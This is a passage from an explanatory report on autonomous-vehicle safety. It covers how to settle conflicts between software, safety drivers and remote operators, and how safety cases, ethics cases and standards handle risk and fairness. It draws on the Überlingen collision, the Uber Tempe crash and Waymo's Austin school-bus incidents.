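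Markey's office regards overseas operators as a serious risk, partly because of this extra delay. But even at 50 km/h a vehicle travels less than 3 metres in that time, and many questions concern vehicles that have already stopped. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Delay is a stronger concern for Tesla's remote driving, although a car at 10 mph covers only 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

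The operator's thinking time is the larger problem, and it rules out remote help in an emergency. Software that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop from 50 km/h in about 21 metres. If it instead waited five seconds for an answer before braking, it would need about 83 metres. Waymo says that its remote operators are not there for real-time collision avoidance. An operator could help with the half-hidden pedestrian only if the vehicle had already slowed down or stopped.

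### Opposite orders over Überlingen

A mid-air collision in 2002 shows what can go wrong when two sources of authority give different orders. On 1 July that year, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which coordinates its advice between converging aircraft so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, and from Learmount's account of the recordings in the aviation press.

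| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tu-154 crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the 757 crew to descend and the Tu-154 crew to climb |
| 34 | The 757 crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tu-154 crew |
| 22 | TCAS advises the 757 crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757 crew tells the controller about its descent |
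| 8 | TCAS advises the Tu-154 crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tu-154 crew followed the controller and the 757 crew followed TCAS, so both descended. They would probably not have collided if both crews had obeyed the same authority. If both had followed TCAS, the Tu-154 would have climbed. If both had followed only the controller, the 757 would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tu-154 would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

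The controller could not see the conflict between the two orders, because TCAS did not yet send its advice to the ground automatically. He gave his first order seven seconds before TCAS gave its own, and the 757 crew's report came only 13 seconds before the collision.

The rules in force did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. In their guidance, Europe's aviation authorities told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. The Tu-154's flight manual described visual lookout and obeying the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. International procedures warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to TCAS advice, but also preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority". BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

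The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets these procedures, later made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS advice even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, also gives the advice priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

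TCAS gets priority over a controller because it can coordinate the two aircraft within seconds, and a controller who can't see its advice cannot. This doesn't mean a machine should always have priority over a person. Two robotaxis meeting in a narrow street would need a similar rule only if their software coordinated which one gives way.

People do not always follow a written rule. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had first followed TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a news summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum.

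### One safety driver in Tempe

A clear line of authority also fails if the person at the top is not paying attention. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver could have overridden the software at any time, but she had been looking at her phone.

Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The board concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency.

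The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, while drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a prompt. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Companies therefore can't rely on the software to alert safety drivers to its own mistakes.

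A second person in the car can help without having a vote, by taking over the paperwork and telling the driver to put the phone away. This works less well if each person assumes the other is watching the road.

Remote operators can lose concentration too, and companies manage this differently. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, with lunch and other breaks. The letters do not show how either schedule affects operators' mistakes.

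### A wrong answer in Austin

In at least one of the Austin school-bus incidents, on 12 January, a stopped Waymo car drove past the bus because a remote operator wrongly answered "No". The NTSB's preliminary report does not specify whether operators were involved in the other Austin incidents. The board later added an Austin incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

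The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Waymo's software fix worked. On 9 November it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and it says most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports 19 violations recorded by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

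NHTSA describes the defect as passing a bus after first slowing or stopping for it. An operator's wrong answer or a change in the software's assessment of the signals could produce that pattern. Records of the questions and answers in each case would show which was the cause.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from an operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the January incident casts doubt on this. The companies' claim is more plausible when an operator suggests a path through a cyclist, whom the sensors can detect, than when an operator confirms whether a bus's signals are active. The software requests that confirmation because its own reading is uncertain, so it may have no good way to recognise a wrong answer.

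It can still treat the answer as evidence instead of as a command. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1. An operator who is right 99% of the time replies "No", which divides the odds by 99:

$$\frac{9}{99} \approx 0.091 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.083$$

If passing a loading school bus is 99 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the action threshold is 0.01 and the car should stay where it is. A second "No" from an equally accurate operator would reduce the probability to about 0.0009, and the car could go. This assumes the two operators err independently, which is doubtful if both see the same blurred image. The car has already stopped, though, so a second opinion would take only a few more seconds.

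Nobody outside the companies can estimate how often vehicles act on wrong answers from operators, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. If one trip in ten relied on an operator's answer and one answer in 10,000 was wrong, Waymo's cars would act on about four wrong answers a week. Waymo says the raw number of requests is not material to judging its software, since most resolve themselves. It could instead publish how many answers its cars acted on and what share later review found to be wrong.

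Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use remote operators overseas. About half of its remote operators work there, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence, not a US one. The office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, but the Austin case is weak evidence for that because the operator was in Michigan. Comparing each site's error rates on the same questions would give better evidence than the operators' location or licences. Markey (2026) has since told NHTSA that the industry urgently needs federal oversight.

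### Four rules for conflicting commands

The table compares four rules for settling a disagreement between the software, a safety driver and a remote operator in two situations. In the first, the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h towards the half-hidden pedestrian. In the second, the vehicle has stopped for a school bus, and the remote operator wrongly says it can go.

| Rule | Half-hidden pedestrian | School bus |
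| --- | --- | --- |
| The person in the vehicle overrides | Brakes if the safety driver notices in time | Waits if the safety driver sees the signals |
| The remote operator overrides | The command probably arrives too late | Drives on |
| The most cautious command wins | Slows if anyone in a position to act wants to | Waits if the software or safety driver says "wait" |
| The machine may refuse an unsafe command | Follows the software's own plan unless somebody intervenes in time | Waits only if the software recognises that the answer is wrong |

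Giving priority to the person in the vehicle makes sense while the software is still being tested. They can see the whole scene and brake without a communication delay. But they share the vehicle's viewpoint, so a parked van may hide a pedestrian from both the person and the vehicle. They may also take over when the software would have coped, and a sudden takeover can itself be dangerous.

Remote operators should rarely have the final say over a moving vehicle, because they see the scene through cameras and with a slight delay. They are more useful once the vehicle has stopped, particularly if they know something that the sensors can't detect, such as which road the police have closed.

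Following the most cautious command would have kept the Waymo car behind the stop line in Austin, as long as the software kept outputting "wait". This is a version of the "any one can stop" rule, so it also causes many more false alarms. And sometimes no command is clearly the most cautious. Over Überlingen, neither climbing nor descending was safer in itself. Similarly, staying still could be the worst option for a vehicle stopped on a railway crossing.

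Letting the vehicle refuse commands protects against those that are out of date or physically dangerous, but it can also block good ones. Suppose a police officer waves traffic across a solid line to get round a crash, and the remote operator tells the vehicle to follow. Software that never lets the vehicle cross a solid line will refuse, and the vehicle may block an ambulance.

A combination seems better than any of the four alone. While the vehicle is moving, a safety driver should be able to slow it without anyone's agreement. Once it has stopped because of a safety doubt, restarting should require more evidence than one operator's answer. That evidence could come from a second operator, another camera angle or a clear change in the scene, such as the bus folding in its stop arms. If the vehicle is in a dangerous place, the fallback should be to move somewhere safer instead of waiting.

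This would leave some vehicles stopped for longer than necessary, so the developer would need a time limit after which a more senior operator takes charge. Waymo already has a team of more experienced operators for collisions and other emergencies. The developer also needs to tell everyone involved which rule applies at each stage, since a safety driver who expects the remote operator to handle a problem may not act in time.

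### Following nearby drivers

Human drivers nearby make judgements about the road too, as well as the people supervising the vehicle. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, propose that an automated car should follow what those drivers consistently do. If every car ahead swerves at the same spot, there is probably something there, even if the automated car's sensors have missed it.

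Their method measures how other cars change position and direction. It looks at three groups: cars that have passed through the automated car's current position, cars in its lane, and all cars nearby. The car then chooses the plan with the highest value of

$$R = R_{own} - \beta \sum_i \sum_j \frac{d(\mu_{ij}, \psi_i)}{\sigma_{ij}^2}$$

$R_{own}$ is the plan's ordinary score for things such as avoiding collisions and staying in lane. For each feature $i$ of the car's movement, $\psi_i$ is the planned value, $\mu_{ij}$ is the average in group $j$, and $d$ is the distance between them. $\sigma_{ij}^2$ is the variance in that group, and $\beta$ is the weight given to fitting in.

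Dividing by the variance makes the car follow others only when they agree. Suppose the three cars ahead moved 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 metres to the left. Their average is 1.5 and their variance is 0.01, so driving straight on incurs a penalty of 1.5/0.01 = 150. If they had moved 0, 1.5 and 3.0 metres, the average would be the same, but the variance would be 2.25 and the penalty only about 0.7.

Landolfi and Dragan tested this in simulation. The car swerved round a stalled vehicle that it could not detect, where an ordinary automated car crashed. It also moved over for an ambulance because the other cars did. When the other cars were speeding, it exceeded the speed limit too, though by less. When three cars ahead left the motorway, it wrongly followed them off.

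In Landolfi and Dragan's surveys, people preferred the cohesive car when they saw that it could prevent collisions, and they tolerated mistakes such as taking a wrong exit. They still preferred it when the researchers removed the collision scenario. Participants answered as passengers or as other drivers, and a pedestrian might feel differently about a car that speeds up because the cars around it are speeding.

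The method resembles a live vote that drivers cast by moving their cars, usually without knowing it. Like other votes, it is less reliable when people copy each other or make the same mistake. If one driver swerves round a plastic bag and four others follow, the car counts five judgements when there may have been only one.

An incident in Austin is a more serious counterexample. After the Waymo car stopped for the school bus on 12 January, four human-driven vehicles passed the bus before the remote operator answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. A car that gave enough weight to the behaviour of nearby drivers could have passed the bus even without the operator's mistake.

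Landolfi and Dragan suggest that a more sophisticated choice of $\beta$ could reduce such errors. Under a simpler safeguard, the car could respond to other drivers' behaviour by slowing down or leaving more room, but never by passing a stop signal or breaking the speed limit. It would still avoid the stalled vehicle and move over for the ambulance, as long as it checked that the next lane was clear.

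## Building ethical considerations into a safety case

A developer who requires two operators to agree before a stopped vehicle restarts has to justify that rule to outsiders, usually in the safety case. Most of the evidence in a safety case concerns how often things go wrong and how badly. Even when that evidence is thorough, the safety case can leave out who bears the remaining risk, whether they agreed to it, and whether the risk to one group has risen while the total has fallen.

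Menon and Alexander point out that nobody asked pedestrians to consent to the risk from human drivers either. But a human driver who takes a risk usually shares it. The developer of a driverless car settles nearly all of its minute-by-minute driving decisions in advance and isn't in the car when they go wrong. Menon and Alexander conclude that developers must tell the public which risks they have traded against each other. If a design puts passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', both groups should know. Telling them is reasonable, but it doesn't amount to getting their consent, because a pedestrian who objects can't easily stop using the street.

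### ALARP and positive risk balance

British law requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a developer sets that threshold at £5 million per death prevented. A side camera would cost £12 million over the life of the fleet and prevent three deaths, one each among pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. That is £4 million per death prevented, so the developer has to fit the camera. An engineer who assessed each hazard separately would reject it, because each assessment would count the full £12 million against a single death.

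ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) applies to total risk, so several designs can all meet it while dividing the risk differently. For example, a more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for objects that aren't there, which moves risk to the people in the car behind. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) imagine a vehicle that causes fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid a collision. Total risk would be lower, but smaller pedestrians would bear a disproportionate share of it.

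Positive risk balance is a different test, which compares the vehicle with human drivers. A German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated vehicles in 2017, and the German car industry has since used it as its main guide to acceptable safety, according to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The table applies these changes to invented starting figures.

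| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car occupants | 8,000 | 7,000 | −1,000 |
| Pedestrians | 2,000 | 2,100 | +100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,100 | −900 |

The vehicles pass because total deaths fall by 9%, even though pedestrian deaths rise by 5%. Many people both drive and walk, and most of them would probably be safer overall, but someone who never travels by car gets only the extra risk.

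The comparison with human drivers can also mislead. Suppose human drivers in older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and human drivers in cars with automatic emergency braking have 80. An automated vehicle that also has emergency braking has 90. Its developer can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than human drivers in older cars, but the reduction comes entirely from the braking system, and the automated driving adds crashes. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver-supervised automation feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

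Death rates also vary by road type. In Pennsylvania, the rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type as on the safest. A robotaxi that avoids dangerous roads and bad weather could look several times safer than the average driver without driving any better.

Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen use a figure of roughly one death per 74 million miles for human drivers in the United States. A fleet would have to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Less serious crashes give an earlier indication, but one defective update could cause a cluster of deaths that previous crashes gave no reason to expect.

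### Several limits instead of one total

Koopman and Widen regard positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They want an acceptably safe vehicle to meet six conditions at once:

- It causes no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It does not drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person.
- It conforms to the industry's agreed safety standards.
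- It satisfies regulators about particular dangerous features, as well as about its overall record.
- It addresses ethical and equity concerns.

They give two deliberately extreme examples of why the total isn't enough. In one, road deaths fall by half but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90% but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign.

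Limits can lead to a different choice from minimising the total. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a developer has two designs.

| | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Design X | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Design Y | 66 | 19 | 85 |

X minimises total deaths, but requiring that no group does worse than it does now means choosing Y, which kills ten more people a year. Those extra deaths are the strongest argument against limits. Koopman and Widen reply partly by predicting that the public won't accept a vehicle that shifts risk onto vulnerable people. That may well be true, but what people will accept can differ from what is right. A better reply is that the choice is rarely final. A regulator could refuse X until the developer has fixed whatever is killing the extra pedestrians, or has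 shown that no affordable fix exists.

Somebody also has to decide which groups to consider. With enough groups, at least one will seem worse off by chance. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests, one per group, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The regulator should therefore name the groups before the data arrive, choosing them for their exposure or vulnerability.

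### From an ethical principle to a safety requirement

In *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Menon and Alexander (2017) proposed an "ethics case" to accompany the safety case, and they developed it into a full method in later papers. They distinguish engineering ethics (how honestly and carefully the developers work) from implemented ethics (the priorities built into the vehicle's behaviour). The developer needs to defend both, because a scrupulous team can still build a car that favours its own passengers.

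The main example, from the philosopher Patrick Lin, concerns a vehicle's position in its lane when it has a small car on one side and a lorry on the other. Human drivers typically keep closer to the small car. This protects the vehicle's own passengers, because a crash with a small car would hurt them less, but it puts the small car's occupants at greater risk. Keeping closer to the lorry could make injuries to other people less likely. But a developer who designed the vehicle to keep closer to heavier or better-protected vehicles would be deliberately adding to the risk of people who had chosen a safe vehicle.

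The figures below are invented. They show how the total can fail to settle the question.

| Injuries per billion km | Own passengers | Small car | Lorry | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer the small car | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Centre of the lane | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Nearer the lorry | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If no reasonably practicable change would reduce the total below 10, all three positions could be ALARP. To choose among them, the developer needs a stated policy for balancing one risk against another, which Menon and Alexander call a risk profile. Under "fairness in outcome", the developer tries to bring all the risks to a similar level and so works on the largest first. That favours the centre, where the worst-off group has a risk of 5, compared with 6 or 7 in the other two positions.

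Under "fairness in improvement", the developer tries to cut every risk by the same amount. Menon and Alexander suggest that this could correspond to imitating human drivers, so that the risks keep roughly the same proportions as before. But cutting unequal risks by the same amount changes their proportions. If the vehicle starts nearer the small car and the developer cuts each risk by 1, the risks fall from 2, 7 and 1 to 1, 6 and 0, and the small car's share of the total rises from 70% to 86%. To keep the proportions, the developer would have to cut each risk by the same percentage.

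The ethics case has five claims. Claim A1 is that the developers followed a proper code of conduct, with audit and training records as evidence. Claims B1 to E1 lead from the principle to the vehicle's behaviour. Menon and Alexander don't apply these four to the lane example, but doing so might look like this.

| Step | Claim | Lane example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the principle and check it against law and local norms | B1 | No group should bear a much higher risk than the others because of the vehicle's position in its lane |
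| Choose a risk profile | C1 | Fairness in outcome |
| Make the design decision | C1 | Keep to the centre, whatever is alongside |
| Write the safety requirement | C1 | The average distance from the lane centre must differ by less than 5 cm between small cars and lorries |
| Show that the vehicle meets it | D1 | Track tests and road recordings with each type of vehicle alongside |
| Look for conflicts that emerge later | E1 | Repeat the comparison after every software update |

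Claim B1 concerns what people would expect from an automated vehicle in that place, which may differ from how human drivers behave there. The norms for a motorway differ from those near a school. Evidence for the claim could include regulations, earlier designs and the results of public consultations.

Claim E1 is particularly useful for driving policies learned from human drivers. Such a policy could pick up their habit of moving towards small cars without any engineer having chosen it. The original requirement would expose the habit, because somebody would already be measuring the distance.

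Menon and Alexander arrange the work in seven phases: examining the developers' ethics, identifying local norms, setting requirements, building the system, testing it, monitoring it in use and withdrawing it. Serious doubts in the first phase can stop the project. The team returns to the requirements if a test fails. If they discover a conflict once the vehicle is on the road, they go back to the norms, since the vehicle may have met a situation that nobody had considered.

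They also recommend describing more than the size of each risk. Two equal risks may affect different people, have different causes, or cause harm in different places and at different times. A collision injures people at the scene, but a traffic jam can harm a patient whose ambulance is stuck several streets away.

The method makes ethical choices visible but does not show which one is right. A developer that favoured its own passengers could complete the same table, with a different principle in the top row and good evidence in the others. The only obstacle would be the check against law and local norms. Menon and Alexander left a full case study for later work.

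### PRAISE and the city robotaxi

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) go further in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* by including a standard of acceptability. The main claim in their template, PRAISE, is that using a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated context will be ethically acceptable. They count this use as acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

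Four principles from medical ethics support this claim. Beneficence means the system does people some good, and non-maleficence means it causes no unjustified harm. Respect for autonomy protects people's ability to live by their own reasons. Justice concerns how fairly the benefits, risks and constraints are distributed, and it takes priority over the other three. Transparency supports all four by giving people the information they need to check the claims.

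Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with a hypothetical robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The developer produces one matrix each for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. Here is a condensed version of all three matrices.

| Group | Possible benefits | Remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
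| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | A lone passenger at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken group |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, being filmed, worse detection of people missing from the training data | They need to be able to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions |
| Human taxi drivers | None, unless somebody compensates them | Loss of work | Other road users' choices may affect theirs |
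| Developer and operator | Income | Financial, legal and reputational damage | Not assessed |

For each benefit, the developer has to state its kind, its likelihood and how much it matters to the people who receive it. For each risk, the developer has to state its kind, likelihood and severity. The developer also has to keep monitoring both. For example, if it claims cleaner air as a benefit, it has to keep measuring air quality.

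The justice argument then deals with trade-offs in three stages. The developer first removes unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, and anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated. People at risk must also be free of undue constraints on their autonomy. The taxi drivers' position is unacceptable until somebody offers them something worthwhile, such as retraining. If the developer can't remove an unacceptable combination, it shouldn't deploy the service.

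Next, the developer checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers as a whole might benefit while disabled people can't get into the cars. If the robotaxis displace affordable transport, poorer residents might have to go further to find it.

Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the three matrices together. They use reflective equilibrium, which means moving back and forth between their intuitions, general ethical principles and practical facts. They propose changes until everyone can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise. For example, they might agree to the robotaxi service on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed level. They might also require changes to the streets for vulnerable pedestrians.

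Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful participants could dominate this discussion. They consider asking everyone to reason as if they didn't know their own position in society, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, but doubt that real people can do this. They prefer T. M. Scanlon's approach, in which participants look for terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. An independent person, such as an ethicist, would keep the discussion focused on finding such terms.

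This procedure is itself a demanding aggregation rule. If deployment needs the agreement of 12 groups and each independently agrees with probability 0.9, all 12 will agree only 28% of the time. The word "reasonably" is meant to prevent endless vetoes, but somebody must decide which objections are reasonable. If the developer decides, it can dismiss the taxi drivers' objections. It would be better for the independent chair to decide, and to publish a reason for setting aside each objection.

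The template also leaves open how far "affected" extends. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the people who mine the minerals for the cars or label the training images, and future generations who live with the environmental damage. They presented PRAISE as a conceptual model and had not yet applied it to a real system. They also had no settled ways to measure psychological harm, loss of autonomy or the value of a benefit.

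### Reflect, act, justify

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) focuses more on how a team builds the argument. Before designing anything, the team reflects on its ethical goal and on the properties that the system and the project would need to meet it. The team then works to establish those properties, and uses evidence of its actions to justify the claim that it has met the goal. The cycle repeats throughout the system's life. Starting early lets the team stop cheaply if it finds that the project isn't worth pursuing.

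Their most useful contribution for a safety engineer is the warrant, the reason why a piece of evidence supports a claim. A knock at the door is good evidence that a friend has arrived only if you were expecting the friend then. Suppose a developer claims that its vehicle protects both wheelchair users and pedestrians, and shows that the detector finds 99% of each in test images. That supports the claim only if the images resemble real streets and equal detection leads to equal protection. Protection might be unequal if, for example, the software detects a wheelchair but predicts its movements badly. Writing the warrant down gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

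Burr and Leslie prefer templates that emerge from real assurance cases or from discussions with the people affected, because these would be more legitimate than templates imposed from above. Porter and colleagues provide the structure in advance and invite affected people to help complete and revise it. For a commercial robotaxi, the ready-made structure seems the safer starting point. A company free to choose its own ethical goal could choose one it already meets, whereas PRAISE at least requires it to fill in the row for taxi drivers.

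### A draft argument for one aggregation rule

None of these methods includes a claim about how to combine conflicting safety judgements, but each could include one. In Menon and Alexander's method, how bad a missed hazard is relative to a false alarm is part of the stated ethics (B1), and the aggregation rule is a design decision (C1). In PRAISE, the rule affects the remaining risk, while the choice of judges is also a question of justice.

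The following draft safety case is an invented example. It concerns a driverless car that has stopped for a school bus because its software flagged the bus's signals as possibly active. Two remote operators separately answer the question "Are the signals active?", and the car may restart only if both say "No". The main claim is that this rule is acceptably safe and fair for restarting beside school buses in one named city.

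| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right people judge: trained operators answer the factual question, and a public panel sets the cost ratio | Operators' test results, and the panel's membership and published reasons | Operators guess when the image is poor, or the panel leaves out an exposed group such as schoolchildren's families |
| Two matching answers are enough, and one is not | A calculation from measured error rates, and a comparison with using one or three operators | Error rates rise, or the software becomes less reliable |
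| The operators rarely make the same mistake | Tests on recordings with known answers, including blurred and partly blocked views | Both wrongly answer "No" in more than 0.11% of scenes with active signals |
| Dissent changes what happens | Records of every disagreement, the car's action and the later review | Cars restart despite a disagreement, or nobody reviews the records |

The second claim is based on the calculation for the Austin bus. With operators who are right 99% of the time, one "No" left the probability of active signals above the action threshold of 0.01, and a second, independent "No" was needed to bring it below.

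The third claim is needed because the operators may not be independent. Let $x$ be the share of scenes with active signals in which both operators wrongly say "No". When the signals are off, both correctly say "No" about 98% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1 and have to fall below 1 to 99, so

$$9 \times \frac{x}{0.98} < \frac{1}{99} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 0.0011$$

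If the operators' mistakes were independent, $x$ would be 0.0001 and the rule would pass easily. But if 0.2% of these scenes produce an image that misleads everybody, $x$ is at least 0.002 and the rule fails, even though each operator is still right 99% of the time. The developer could then give the second operator a different camera view.

To be 95% confident that $x$ is below the limit, the developer would need to test the operators on about 2,700 suitable recordings without a single shared mistake. The recordings should show scenes that made the software hesitate, since clear views would make the operators look better than they are. The developer should also mix the tests into ordinary work so that operators don't know which questions are tests.

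If one operator says "Yes" and the other says "No", the car stays where it is and a more senior operator looks at the scene. The record includes both answers and the reasons for them. If a later review shows that the dissenter was right, the developer checks whether the same mistake went unnoticed in cases where the operators agreed. Frequent disagreement about one kind of scene may also mean that the question is unclear.

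Some dissent is about values, as when an operator thinks the panel gives too little weight to missed hazards. The operator should send that objection to the panel, and the panel should publish a reply by a set deadline. If the operator instead answered "Yes" to everything, they would be changing the threshold without anyone knowing.

### What three standards require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence, and an independent assessment of it. It lists many hazards and common errors for the developer to consider. The developer also has to choose measurements that would show, once vehicles are in use, that a claim is no longer true. In the draft above, the rate of shared mistakes would be one of these. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for safety, and it doesn't cover ethical decisions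 about a vehicle's behaviour and release.

ISO 39003, published in 2023, is international guidance on the ethical side of safety for autonomous vehicles. It sets out issues that developers should consider when they design how a vehicle makes decisions, but it doesn't specify which outcomes are right or what technical method to use. A developer could follow it and still choose any of the three lane positions.

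IEEE 7000 (2021) describes a process for any kind of system. The organisation studies where people will use the system, asks those affected which values are at stake, ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. These steps are similar to the first half of Menon and Alexander's method. Ranking values already involves combining people's views, so the choice of participants and voting rule can change the requirements.

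A developer could use IEEE 7000 to find the values, ISO 39003 to check for omissions and UL 4600 to organise the safety evidence. None of the three standards appears to prescribe a rule for combining conflicting safety judgements. Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, treats conformance to standards as only one of the six conditions in his paper with Widen.

### Objections to arguing for safety and ethics

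The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

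An ethics case could be worse in this respect, because evidence may never disprove a weak argument about fairness, whereas a faulty fuel pipe eventually leaks. Companies could also use an ethics case to make a harmful project look respectable.

Burr and Leslie reply that a written argument is easier to attack than a general assurance, because its gaps are visible. They want outsiders to be able to question it, and they treat it as a document that the team revises as evidence arrives. Porter and colleagues similarly say that an assurance case gives reasons for a claim that later evidence can defeat.

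That reply works only if critics can see the argument. The seven companies that Senator Markey questioned wouldn't tell him how often their remote operators intervene, so they seem unlikely to publish their weakest claims. A regulator should at least have full access to the argument. It could also pay a separate team to argue that the vehicle is unsafe or unfair, and judge that team by the real problems it finds. Listing in advance what would defeat each claim also helps, because it is harder to explain away a result that you have already agreed would count against you.

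Another objection is that ethical principles can support almost any decision. The academic Luke Munn calls AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues answer that PRAISE defines its terms, allows for trade-offs and will matter more as regulators adopt similar ideas. Some medical ethicists object to the four principles because they think each hard case is unique and should be judged by comparison with clear ones. Porter and colleagues think the two approaches can work together, and do not claim that their principles are the only way to make a system ethical.

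The lane example shows that the problem remains even when the principles are fairly precise. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission report recommends that automated vehicles not increase the risk to any category of road user, and suggests that they adapt their behaviour to redress existing inequalities in risk. Suppose human drivers keep nearer the small car. Moving to the centre would redress an inequality by cutting the small car's risk from 7 to 5, but it would raise the passengers' risk from 2 to 4. A developer could cite the second recommendation to justify moving or the first to justify staying.

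Better engineering sometimes removes the conflict. If improved braking halved every risk, a vehicle in the centre would have risks of 2, 2.5 and 0.5, and no group would be worse off than with a human driver. When better engineering doesn't remove the conflict, a public body has to decide which principle takes priority. If it decides before the developer compares designs, the developer can't choose whichever principle favours the cheapest design.

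## Writing ethical priorities as rules a machine can follow

Suppose a public body decides that a cyclist's safety matters more than keeping to the lane. The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses a path, can't apply that priority directly. The rules must also specify how much room to give the cyclist, whether giving slightly less is worse than putting a wheel over the line, and what to do if every path breaks some rule.

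### How a rulebook works

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road.

How a violation is scored affects how a vehicle behaves once it has to break the rule. If any speed above 45 km/h scored 1, 46 km/h would score the same as 90, so the rule wouldn't discourage a car already over the limit from going faster. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time the car spends over the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid hitting someone.

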